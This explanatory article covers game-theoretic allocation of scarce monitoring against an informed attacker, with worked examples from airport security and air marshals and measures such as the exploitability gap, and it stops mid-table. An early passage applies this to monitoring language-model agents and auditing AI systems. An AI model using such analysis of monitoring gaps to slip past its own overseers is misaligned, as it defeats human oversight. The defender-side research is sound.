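# Game-theoretic allocation of limited monitoring against an adaptive attacker, and its gain over uniform monitoring

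## Deciding what to monitor when not everything can be monitored

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards, inspectors or sensors to watch every target, and an attacker who learns something about how the defender uses them before choosing where to strike. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, use the model to work out how often the defender should watch each target. The obvious alternative is to watch every target equally often, at random. The two approaches can be compared by how much a well-informed attacker could gain against each.

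Much of the field grew out of work at Los Angeles International Airport, which has eight terminals and six inbound roads. The computer scientist Milind Tambe recalled in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that its police had too few dog teams for all the terminals and too few officers for checkpoints on all the roads. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of three dog teams that work terminals 1, 3 and 6 on one day and terminals 2, 4 and 6 on another. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight terminals, and each leaves five without a dog. Somebody planning an attack can visit the airport for weeks beforehand and, if the teams follow a schedule, will know which five terminals are uncovered on a given day.

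The same shortage arises in monitoring AI systems. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of language-model agents that work by sending each other messages, and whose operator cannot check every message channel equally closely. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats the auditing of AI systems by a limited pool of reviewers as the same allocation problem.

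### Origins

The mathematics predates these uses and comes from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should proceed when limited to examining a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis recast it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can inspect on only some days, and the smuggler, who may act once, knows how many inspections there are and learns of each one as it happens.

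Dividing inspections evenly can be a mistake when the attacker sees them happen, even with only two days and one inspection. Suppose a smuggler gains 1 if he gets through, loses 1 if the inspector catches him, and gets nothing if he never tries. If the inspector picks the day by tossing a fair coin, the smuggler can wait out the first day and act on the second only if the inspection has been used. This happens half the time, so he earns 1/2 on average. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a general formula, which in this case has the inspector inspect on the first day with probability 1/3. The smuggler then earns at most 1/3 on average, whatever he does.

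In 1966 Michael Maschler added the idea that the inspector could announce the inspection probabilities in advance and stick to them. In the version that von Stengel analyses, where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the other party then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. Game theorists now use the name Stackelberg game for any game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing.

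*Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, dates security games from about 2006, starting with the Los Angeles terminals. The defender in a typical security game spreads monitors over places or systems, some of which are worth far more to an attacker than others, whereas Dresher's inspector had to spread inspections over time.

### Targets, placements and losses

A *target* is anything an attacker could attack and a defender could monitor, such as a terminal, a server, a message channel or a task. The *monitoring budget*, m, is how many of the n targets the defender can monitor at once. With three dog teams in Los Angeles, m is 3 and n is 8.

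The *realised placement* is the set of targets that the defender actually monitors on one occasion. A defender who wants to be unpredictable chooses a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over the possible placements, and draws a new placement from it at random each time. In an example from *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), the attacker can always succeed against any fixed placement of the defending drones, but a mixture of three placements, each with probability 1/3, gives a 2/3 chance that a defending drone is in the neighbourhood.

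What matters to any single target is its *coverage probability*, the chance that the defender is monitoring it when the attack comes. To find it, add up the probabilities of all the placements that include the target. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, writes this as

x_i = Σ_e p_e e_i

where p_e is the probability of drawing placement e, and e_i is 1 if that placement includes target i and 0 if it does not. Pita and colleagues describe a case small enough to check by hand. There are three checkpoint sites, A, B and C, and officers for two of them. The mixed strategy picks A and B with probability 0.70, A and C with probability 0.15, and B and C with probability 0.15. Site A then has a coverage probability of 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, as does site B, and site C has 0.30. The three figures add up to 2, which is the budget, because every draw uses both checkpoints.

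A defender can also choose the coverage probabilities first and then find a mixed strategy that produces them. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) gives the rule: if the m monitors are interchangeable and can go anywhere, then for any coverage probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to no more than m, some mixed strategy produces them. The largest dog-team game that Pita and colleagues built had 784 possible actions for the police but only eight terminals, and choosing eight coverage probabilities is much easier than choosing a probability for each of 784 actions. The rule doesn't always apply, because real monitors cannot always go anywhere. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which cannot move instantly from the east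 stands of a stadium to the west stands.

The model also includes what each side stands to gain or lose. In the standard form, which Sinha and colleagues set out, each target has four payoffs, one each for the defender and the attacker if the target is attacked while monitored, and one each if it is attacked while unmonitored. The state of the other targets does not affect the outcome. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses, so two of the four payoffs are redundant. Xu cites ticket inspection on a metro, where the fare or the fine moves from one side to the other. The airport game was not zero-sum, because Pita and colleagues allowed for an attacker who benefits from the publicity even when the police catch him.

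An *adaptive attacker* chooses its attack based on what it has learned about the defence. How much it has learned matters greatly. The usual assumption in the Stackelberg form is that the attacker knows every target's coverage probability but not where the monitors are on a given day. For example, an attacker who has watched an airport for months still cannot tell where the dogs will be this morning. The attacker's *best response* is the attack that gains it the most, on average, against that defence. The *worst-case loss* is the defender's expected loss when the attacker plays a best response, and a better defence has a smaller worst-case loss. The expected loss is an average over the random placements, since on any one day the monitor is either at the attacked target or not.

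### What uniform monitoring is

Monitoring is *uniform* when every target has the same coverage probability, m/n. With three dog teams and eight terminals, this probability is 3/8, or 0.375. Pita and colleagues compare their system with a "uniform random strategy" of this kind, which assigns dogs to terminals at random with equal probability.

The definition requires equal *probabilities*, not just equal shares of time. A rota that moves three dog teams round eight terminals in strict turn covers each terminal on three days out of eight. But for someone who has worked out the rota, the probability that a terminal is covered on a given day is either 1 or 0. Pita and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police had previously alternated their checkpoints, a routine which an attacker could work out in the same way.

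People in charge of security often mistake a pattern for randomness. Many of the stadium security directors whom Kantor and Roberts consulted considered checking "every nth person" random. A team of three could defeat this check. The first goes through, stands inside with a phone and counts to find the spacing. The other two then swap places in the queue if necessary, so that the one with the weapon is not the nth. One director recalled a scheme for picking screening lanes at random that gradually became picking them in turn. Pita and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were poor at producing random sequences, which is a good reason to leave random selection to a machine. Kantor and Roberts roughly estimate that an extra security measure applied to 30% of cases provides about 30% of its full benefit if the cases are chosen randomly, but very little if an adversary can predict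 which ones will be chosen.

A rota does have one advantage, in that it eventually covers everyone. Kantor and Roberts discuss a federal recommendation to re-check the backgrounds of a randomly chosen tenth of employees every year. After ten years, about 35% of employees (0.9 to the tenth power) will never have been re-checked, which is a serious defect if the aim is to reach everybody. Covering everyone is worth much less against an attacker who can choose when to act, because he needs only one gap that he can foresee.

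Uniform monitoring also differs from random monitoring weighted by the value of the targets. In Route Fifty's *There's more to randomization than just doing stuff randomly*, Tambe compares uniform randomization to a roll of the dice, which treats every element as equally significant, although in practice some things need more protection than others. The mixed strategy above is weighted toward the valuable sites, A and B, and gives site C coverage of 0.30, compared with 2/3 under uniform monitoring. A defender might use a rule of thumb and make coverage proportional to value, or might calculate the coverage that leaves an informed attacker the least to gain. Security games use the second method, which generally gives different numbers from the first.

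### Why it serves as the baseline

All such weights have to come from somewhere. For the Los Angeles system, according to Route Fifty, the developers worked with the airport police on the defender's side of the valuation and with a federally funded centre for terrorism risk analysis on the attacker's side, and then ran simulations of what would happen if the values were wrong. Uniform monitoring needs none of this. It needs only a list of targets and a source of random numbers, and nobody can find a pattern in it beyond the equal odds themselves. (The list does matter. A defender who counts one terminal as two targets has changed n, and with it everybody's share.)

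Uniform monitoring is also the right answer when the targets are alike. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a game in which an inspector picks k days out of n, a spy independently picks the days on which to act, and the score is the number of times the inspector catches the spy. All the days are worth the same, and choosing them uniformly is the only optimal strategy. Rock, paper, scissors has the same symmetry, and Kantor and Roberts note that a player who favours one of the three options gives the opponent an advantage. The usual reason to depart from uniform monitoring is that the targets differ. Even then, researchers still use it as a baseline. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, uses uniform coverage and no coverage as the reference points for a worked security game.

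### Four targets and one monitor

A small example shows how much a defender can lose by monitoring uniformly. The defender has four targets, worth 10, 6, 3 and 1, and a single monitor, so n is 4 and m is 1. The monitor always detects an attack on the target it is watching. The attacker strikes one target, gaining its value if undetected and nothing if detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker knows the probability that each target is monitored, but not which one is actually being monitored.

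If target i is worth v_i and is monitored with probability x_i, an attack on it goes undetected with probability 1 − x_i, so the attacker gains (1 − x_i) v_i on average. The worst-case loss is the largest of these gains across the four targets. Uniform monitoring sets every x_i to 0.25.

| Value of target | Coverage probability | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
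| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The attacker's best response is to strike the target worth 10, so the worst-case loss is 7.5. In a game of this form, the loss under uniform monitoring is always (1 − m/n) times the highest target value. The other three values don't affect the loss, and the monitor spends three quarters of its time on targets that this attacker does not plan to strike.

Uniform random monitoring, with an expected loss of 7.5, does better than a strict rota, because an attacker who knows the rota waits until the monitor is elsewhere and takes the full 10. But it does worse than leaving the monitor permanently and visibly on the most valuable target. The attacker then goes for the next best target and takes 6 with certainty. With values of 10, 6, 3 and 1, a defender who randomises evenly loses more by ignoring the differences between the targets than she saves by being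 unpredictable. This result depends on the values. If the second target were also worth 10, the defender would lose 10 with the fixed monitor and still only 7.5 with uniform monitoring.

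## The best allocation when the attacker learns it first

In the example with targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 1, the defender loses 7.5 with uniform monitoring and 6 with a monitor fixed on the most valuable target. The lowest worst-case loss that one monitor can achieve is 3.75. Finding it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, because the attacker knows the coverage probabilities and predictably strikes the target where his expected gain is highest.

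### Levelling the targets

With no monitoring, the attacker chooses the target worth 10, and covering any other target would not change his choice. The defender therefore adds coverage to that target until it is no better for the attacker than the next one, which is worth 6. If x is the coverage on the first target, attacking it gains him 10(1 − x) on average, which falls to 6 when x reaches 0.4. The attacker is then indifferent between the first two targets, and the defender has 0.6 of coverage left to allocate.

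From here it is useless to cover only one of the two, since he would simply attack the other. She has to raise both and keep them level. To bring both down to 3, where the third target becomes equally attractive, she would need 0.7 on the first and 0.5 on the second. That makes 1.2, and with one monitor her coverage can add up only to 1. The budget therefore runs out while the attacker's gain is somewhere between 6 and 3. Call that gain u. The coverage that holds him to u is 1 − u/10 on the first target and 1 − u/6 on the second, so

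(1 − u/10) + (1 − u/6) = 1

which gives u = 3.75.

| Value of target | Coverage probability | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other allocation does better. To keep the attacker's payoff below 3.75, the defender would need more than 0.625 of a monitor on the first target and more than 0.375 on the second, which adds up to more than the one monitor available.

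The same reasoning works for any list of values. The best coverage of target i is

x_i = max(0, 1 − u/v_i)

where u is the level at which the coverage probabilities add up to the budget, m. If k targets receive coverage, u is k − m divided by the sum of their 1/v_i. The only thing to find out is k, and a wrong guess shows itself at once. Three covered targets in the example would give u = 2/0.6, or about 3.33, but the third target is worth only 3 even with nobody watching it, so it cannot be one of them.

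The best allocation leaves two targets unmonitored because the attacker expects to gain more from the other two. Striking the third target gets him 3 for certain, while striking either of the first two gets him 3.75 on average. Any coverage of the third target would have to come from those two. If the defender moves 0.05 of coverage from the first target to the third, the attacker's expected gain from the first rises from 3.75 to 4.25, and the third, which he was not going to attack, becomes slightly safer. With a second monitor, his expected gain u drops to about 1.67, the third target gets coverage of about 0.44, and only the target worth 1 stays unmonitored. The case for leaving targets unmonitored also depends on the target values being right and on the attacker striking where his expected gain is highest.

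### When the two sides have different stakes

The four-target example needs only one number per target, but the general model uses four payoffs. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical set. If the attacker strikes a covered target, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10. If the target is uncovered, the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30. When the target is covered with probability x, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40x and the defender's is −20 + 25x. At x = 0.75, the attacker expects 0 and the defender expects −1.25. The two players' payoffs need not be equal and opposite. The model usually requires only that covering a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

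The standard solution of a Stackelberg security game with these payoffs is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. It has three conditions:

1. The attacker plays a best response to whatever mixed strategy the defender commits to.
2. If several targets are equally good for him, he picks the one that suits the defender best.
3. The defender, knowing this, commits to the mixed strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff.

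The second condition sounds overly hopeful, and it matters greatly because levelling the targets tends to leave the attacker indifferent between them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a game of three targets and one monitor. The attacker gains 1 from striking any uncovered target and 0 from any covered one, so the targets are all alike to him. The defender gets 0 if he strikes an uncovered target, but she gains 1 if she catches him at target A, 2 at B and 3 at C.

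The defender wants the attacker to try C, but he will do so only if C's coverage is no higher than that of A or B. The most she can put on C is therefore 1/3, with 1/3 on each of the others, which leaves him indifferent among the three. Her expected payoff is 3 × 1/3 = 1 if he picks C and only 1/3 if he picks A. The equilibrium assumes that he picks C.

The defender can get almost the same payoff without relying on the attacker to break ties in her favor. If she lowers the coverage of C to 0.33 and raises A and B to 0.335, C becomes strictly his best choice, and her expected payoff is 0.99. Smaller shifts can bring her payoff as close to 1 as she likes, but never to 1 itself. Theorists assume favorable tie-breaking because without it there would be no best strategy to compute, only an endless series of slightly better ones. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that a strong equilibrium exists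 in every Stackelberg game, whereas the "weak" version, in which the indifferent attacker does whatever is worst for the defender, may not exist. In a zero-sum game, tie-breaking doesn't matter, since targets that are equally good for him are equally bad for her.

The assumption does harm when a defender takes it literally. If she plays exactly 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and the attacker chooses A, she gets a third of what she had calculated. A shift of half a percentage point may also be too small for him to notice. Sometimes she cannot make the shift at all, because she draws him to a target by reducing its coverage slightly, and the target may already have none. This requires a coincidence in the payoffs, such as a third target worth exactly 3.75 in the four-target example, but such coincidences arise quite easily when payoffs are round numbers.

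*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) warns that, in leader–follower games generally, a leader who wrongly assumes a favourable follower can lose an arbitrarily large amount, and it recommends considering the favourable and unfavourable cases together. According to *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers*, similar techniques solve both cases when there is a single follower, although those for the unfavourable case are more involved.

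### Linear programmes and ORIGAMI

When each target has four payoffs, the defender's best coverage depends on which target the attacker will choose, and that choice depends on her coverage. The standard method is to assume the attacker will choose a particular target, find the best coverage under that assumption, and repeat this for every other target.

Each guess leads to a *linear programme*, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly even with thousands of unknowns. For a guessed target k, Xu's programme maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on k, subject to two kinds of constraint. The attacker must do at least as well at k as at any other target, and some mixture of real placements must produce the coverage. The defender solves one programme per target and keeps the best answer.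 In the game with targets A, B and C, her best expected payoffs from the three programmes are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so she keeps the third and expects an attack on C.

Some guesses about which target the attacker will prefer are impossible. In the four-target example, one monitor cannot make the target worth 3 the attacker's favourite, because the defender would need a total coverage of 1.2 to make the targets worth 10 and 6 no more attractive. The programmes for those two targets both have solutions, each with a loss of 3.75. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to merge the separate programmes into one. A zero-sum game needs only one programme, which minimises u subject to the attacker gaining no more than u at any target.

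A programme with one unknown for each placement of the monitors has 1.7 × 10^13 unknowns for 100 targets and 10 monitors, as Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate. They used the coverage probabilities as the unknowns instead, which reduces the number to 100. They also developed a faster procedure, ORIGAMI, which avoids the guessing and extends the levelling method to games with four payoffs.

ORIGAMI ranks the targets by what the attacker would gain from each if it were uncovered. It starts with the top target and brings in the others one at a time, working out at each step how much coverage would pull all the targets so far down to the level of the next. If U is the attacker's payoff at an uncovered target and C his payoff at a covered one, the coverage that holds him to u is

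(U − u) / (U − C)

which becomes 1 − u/v when C is 0. The procedure stops when the budget runs out. It then picks, from the targets that are level, the one where an attack suits the defender best.

It can also stop for a reason that never arises when a caught attacker gets nothing. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example, a game in which the defender can place two monitors anywhere.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered |
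|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| B | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| C | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| D | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Coverage of 1/3 on A lowers the attacker's best payoff to 4, and coverage of 2/3 on A and 1 on B lowers it to 3. B is then always monitored and attacking it still yields 3, so the defender cannot lower his payoff further. She should put the remaining third of a monitor on C or D, where it has no effect. Adding it to A would make him switch to B, and an attack on B is far worse for her than one on A.

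The defender's payoffs have little effect on the optimal coverage. They determine which of the tied targets she would like him to attack, but the coverage formula contains only the attacker's payoffs. This is because lowering the attacker's best gain means raising coverage on every target he is considering, which helps her wherever he strikes. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the formula gives the only optimal coverage if the monitors are interchangeable and can go anywhere, and no target gives the attacker a payoff of exactly u when covered. An agency building such a system should therefore probably spend more effort on estimating what its attackers want than on refining its own valuation, because mistakes about the attacker will do more harm.

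ORIGAMI's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of targets. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) reviews later, faster methods. When a caught attacker gains nothing, as in the four-target example, the time grows only in proportion to the number of targets.

### Several types of attacker

An airport may have to guard against both a thief and an organised group, and the two will value its terminals differently. A *Bayesian* security game models this by giving each possible type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability. The defender does not know which type she will meet, so she must choose one mixed strategy for all of them, and whichever type turns up plays its own best response to that strategy.

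Levelling no longer works, because coverage that makes the targets equally attractive to the thief may leave one target more attractive to the group than the rest. Guessing still works, but the defender now has to guess a target for every type at once. With eight targets, one type requires eight guesses, five types require 8^5, or 32,768, and each further type multiplies the number by eight.

This growth probably cannot be avoided altogether. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also cite a later result showing that, if this belief is correct, no method that fast can guarantee even a good approximate answer.

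The Los Angeles system used a solver called DOBSS, which can handle games of moderate size. Each attacker type responds only to the defender, so the types do not affect each other. DOBSS therefore has one yes-or-no unknown for each pair of type and target, recording whether that type attacks that target, and constraints that make each type choose what is best for it. Five types and eight targets need 40 unknowns rather than 32,768 separate programmes. This makes the problem a *mixed-integer programme*, a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In the worst case the solver still has to search through a great many combinations, but it can usually rule out large groups of them at once. Its developers found DOBSS much faster than the older approach of merging all the types into one attacker with an enormous list of options. However, DOBSS lists every placement, and Korzhyk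 and colleagues consider such methods practical only for small security games.

The difficulty comes from the mismatch between the two sides' payoffs, not just from having several attacker types. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) models airport passenger screening with attackers of different risk levels, each in a zero-sum contest with the defender, so the defender doesn't need to guess which target each type will choose. She can use a single linear programme to minimise the average of the types' best gains, weighted by their probabilities. The programme may still be very large, because screening has complicated rules about which equipment can check which passengers.

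### Monitors that cannot go anywhere

Any method that uses coverage probabilities has to ensure that real monitors can produce them. Interchangeable monitors that are free to go anywhere always can. The United States' Federal Air Marshals, who fly armed on commercial flights to prevent hijackings, are a well-known example of monitors that can't always do so. A marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it started, so covering the outbound flight means covering a return flight too. If no other tour includes either flight, both must have the same coverage probability.

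This first problem is easy to handle by making the tours the unknowns and adding up the coverage that each flight receives. The second problem is harder to see, because probabilities can satisfy every rule on average even when no actual placements could produce them. For example, a defender might have three targets, A, B and C, and two monitors that each watch a pair of targets. No target may have two monitors at once, a rule that Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues include for flights. If the pairs AB, BC and AC each get a monitor with probability 1/2, they use 1.5 monitors on average, which is within the budget. Each target belongs to two pairs, so its coverage is exactly 1, which is also allowed and would mean that every target is always watched.

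But any two of these pairs share a target, so she can use only one pair at a time, which leaves one target unwatched each time. The best coverage she can give all three is 2/3. If each target were worth 9 and a caught attacker got nothing, the linear programme would give a loss of 0, but she would actually lose 3.

How hard it is to find the best feasible strategy depends on where the monitors can go. Xu proves that a fast method exists for solving the whole game, whatever the payoffs, if and only if one exists for a simpler problem. In that problem, each target has a weight, and the goal is to find the single placement of monitors that covers the greatest total weight.

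| What a monitor can do | Example | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Watch any one target | Airport checkpoints | Easy |
| Watch one target from its own list | Police who work only near their station | Easy |
| Move between places at limited speed | Patrol boats protecting ferries | Easy |
| Watch several targets together | Air marshals on tours | NP-hard in general |
| Work only in a team with others | Passenger screening equipment | NP-hard in general |

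In practice, a solver can also use the simpler problem to find the best mixture. It starts with a few placements and computes the best mixture of them. It then finds which targets the attacker would favour against that mixture and adds the placement that best covers those targets. It repeats these two steps until no new placement helps. Xu also shows that the final mixture needs at most n + 1 placements, however many exist, so a defender with 100 targets needs at most 101.

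The hardness results apply to whole families of games, so a particular game can still be easy. In Xu's example, the defender places guards at the junctions of a network in which every junction is linked to every other. Each guard covers all the links at its junction, and every link is worth the same. Finding the best placement for arbitrary link weights is NP-hard on this network, but when the links are worth the same, the best mixed strategy is to choose the junctions uniformly at random.

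Even short tours can make the best allocation hard to compute. Clanin and Bhattacharya report that with interchangeable monitors, the problem is easy as long as each schedule covers at most two targets. If the monitors differ in what they can cover, it is easy only when each watches one target at a time. Every other case is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games.

These limits matter in practice for the air marshals. In 2018 Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues reported that the best exact solver could handle about 200 flights, when some 3,500 international flights left the United States every day. They also proved that air marshal scheduling is hard even to approximate closely in the worst case. Their method solves the linear programme while ignoring the second problem, then randomly rounds the result to schedules that marshals can fly. In their experiments it handled 3,500 flights, ran up to 1,000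 times faster, and lost less than 5% in solution quality. The schedules they tested were evidently easier to approximate than the worst cases in the proofs.

### If the attacker has not been watching

So far the attacker has seen the coverage probabilities, but he may not see them if the officers work undercover or if he does not look. The two sides then in effect choose at the same time, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

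In games generally, the two solutions can be quite different. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, with the first player's payoff written first.

| | Second player chooses c | Second player chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First player chooses b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both choose at once, the first player always does better with a than with b. The second player expects this and chooses c, so each gets 1. But if the first player can commit to tossing a coin between a and b, c and d are equally good for the second player. If he breaks the tie in her favour by choosing d, she gets 2.5 on average. A first player who can commit never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium if the second player breaks ties in her favour, because she can commit to her Nash strategy.

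In many security games, the defender can use a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker has observed it. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a monitor able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. If there are several Nash equilibria, she does not need to know which one the attacker has in mind, because any of her equilibrium strategies paired with any of his is also an equilibrium.

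The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best gain. It then shows that her Stackelberg strategies also minimise it, if the condition holds. Suppose she had committed to a strategy that left him more than the minimum. She could then slightly increase coverage of all the targets that gain him the most, while keeping them his best options. She would be better off whichever he chose, so the original strategy could not have been her best. To keep his gains from these targets equal, she may have to reduce the coverage of a single target, which is possible only if monitors can cover part of a set.

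In the four-target example, the attacker's Nash strategy is to strike the target worth 10 with probability 0.375 and the target worth 6 with probability 0.625. He attacks the less valuable target more often because the defender guards it less. He gains 3.75 on average whether she watches the first target (0.625 × 6) or the second (0.375 × 10). He can therefore secure 3.75 without observing her, and weeks of surveillance would not get him more against her best allocation. He does need to know her payoffs to work out this strategy, whereas an attacker who has seen the coverage needs to know only his own. In a zero-sum game this makes no difference, because his payoffs determine hers, but in other games Korzhyk and colleagues find the Nash assumption harder to justify.

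The airport checkpoints satisfy the condition because each covers one target, but the air marshals do not. In principle, a marshal could fly half of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to let a hijacking on those flights proceed, and the hijackers would have to believe in advance that he would not intervene.

When the condition fails, the gap can be large. Suppose the payoffs for targets A to D are the same as in the table, but a single monitor must cover either A and B together or C and D together. If it covers A and B with probability x, the attacker gains 5 − 3x from A and 4 − x from B, which are equal at x = 0.5. By committing to x = 0.5, the defender can just keep him attacking A, which gives her an expected payoff of 9.5. If he cannot see her strategy, she cannot use it to influence his choice. C and D are never worth attacking, so in the Nash equilibrium she always covers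 A and B, he attacks B, and her payoff is −2.

Something similar happens when the attacker can strike several targets at once, even if monitors can go anywhere. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker can make two strikes and the defender has one monitor. She loses 11 from an attack on one very sensitive target if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. She loses 3 from an attack on either of two other targets if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. If the attacker can see her strategy, she covers the sensitive target with probability 2/3, which is just enough to send him to the other two, and she loses 5 in total. If he cannot see it, covering the sensitive target would not deter him and would reduce her loss by only 1, so she leaves it open. He attacks it every time, and she loses 12.5.

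To find out how common such games are, the same researchers generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each combination of settings. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game and checked whether it was part of any Nash equilibrium. When there was one attack at a time and each monitor had to cover two or three targets together, the strategy failed this check in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often across a wide range of settings. There is no generally accepted strategy yet for a defender who expects a coordinated attack and does not know whether the attackers have been watching. The researchers suggest modelling her uncertainty as a probability that the attacker has observed her strategy, but they leave efficient methods for solving that larger game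 to future work.

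## The exploitability gap as a measure of a defence

A defender who uses a rule of thumb or a trained policy will want to know how much worse it is than the best allocation her budget allows. The *exploitability gap* expresses this as a single number. In a zero-sum game, it is the worst-case loss of her strategy minus the smallest worst-case loss possible with the same budget:

gap(x) = L(x) − L*

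Here L(x) is the worst-case loss of her mixed strategy x, and L* is the lowest L that any of her strategies can achieve. The gap is zero for an optimal strategy and positive for any other.

### Four policies compared

In the example with targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 and a single monitor, L* is 3.75. Making coverage proportional to value gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, since the values add up to 20. The attacker then expects 5 from the first target, 4.2 from the second, 2.55 from the third and 0.95 from the fourth. He strikes the first, and the gap is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25.

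| Policy | Target he strikes | Worst-case loss | Gap | Gain over uniform | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Always watch the top target | 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Proportional to value | 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Optimal | 10 or 6 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 62.5% or 37.5% |

The gain over uniform is the worst-case loss of uniform monitoring minus that of the policy under test. If u stands for uniform monitoring, then

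L(u) − L(x) = [L(u) − L*] − [L(x) − L*] = gap(u) − gap(x)

Since L* cancels, a defender can measure her gain over uniform monitoring without knowing the optimum. But she needs the gap to know how much more she could gain. The proportional rule gains 2.5, and its gap is the further 1.25 that was available. No allocation can gain more than uniform monitoring's gap, which is 3.75 here and would be zero if she had a monitor for every target.

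Unlike the gap, the gain over uniform monitoring can be negative. If the second target were also worth 10, the optimal loss would be 5. A monitor fixed on the first target would then have a gap of 5 and a gain of −2.5.

### General-sum games

When the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, the attacker's gain is no longer the defender's loss, and the definition has to use her own payoff. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, write V(x) for the payoff she gets after the attacker has chosen his best response to x. If x* is the strategy to which she would do best to commit, the gap is

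gap(x) = V(x*) − V(x)

In a zero-sum game V(x) is simply −L(x), and the two definitions agree.

The earlier game with three equally attractive targets, A, B and C, shows how they can differ. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at A, B or C, and her best commitment earns her 1. A cautious defender might instead maximise the payoff she can guarantee wherever he strikes. Korzhyk and colleagues give the coverage for this as 6/11 at A, 3/11 at B and 2/11 at C, which earns her 6/11 at every target. The attacker strikes C, where coverage is lowest, and her gap is 1 − 6/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45. The cautious strategy would be optimal in a zero-sum game, where the attacker wants to minimise her payoff, but this attacker only wants to avoid capture.

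The gap also depends on how the attacker breaks ties. Uniform monitoring has a gap of 0 here if the indifferent attacker picks C and 2/3 if he picks A, so a gap in a general-sum game means little without the tie-breaking rule.

A defender who is unsure of her own payoffs can still partly check an allocation. When monitors are free to cover only part of a set of targets, every optimal commitment also minimises the attacker's best gain, so any allocation that leaves him more than the minimum has a positive gap. The cautious strategy fails this check because it leaves him 9/11 when the defender could have held him to 2/3.

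A small gap on random payoffs, which researchers often use to test allocation methods, is weak evidence that a method works. Krever and colleagues prove that near-optimal defence takes very few resources in such games. They draw each side's stake in each of T targets independently, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single monitor, the defender's expected loss under the best commitment is at most of the order of 1/√T. Among the targets the attacker likes best, there is nearly always one where an attack does the defender almost no harm, and a little coverage of the others sends him there. Real stakes are rarely so independent, but in their experiments similar effects appeared in zero-sum games, and even on realistic maps when only the target values were random.

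### NashConv, regret and detection rate

"Exploitability" usually refers to a pair of strategies, one for each side, and researchers calculate it in different ways. They start from how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. The sum of these two gains is *NashConv*, which is often called exploitability in two-player zero-sum games, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum by the number of players. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the larger of the two gains.

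These all depend on what the attacker is doing, so none of them is the defender's gap. The table pairs proportional coverage with two different attackers.

| Attacker's strategy | NashConv | Average | Larger of the two | Defender's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes 10 with probability 0.375 and 6 with probability 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
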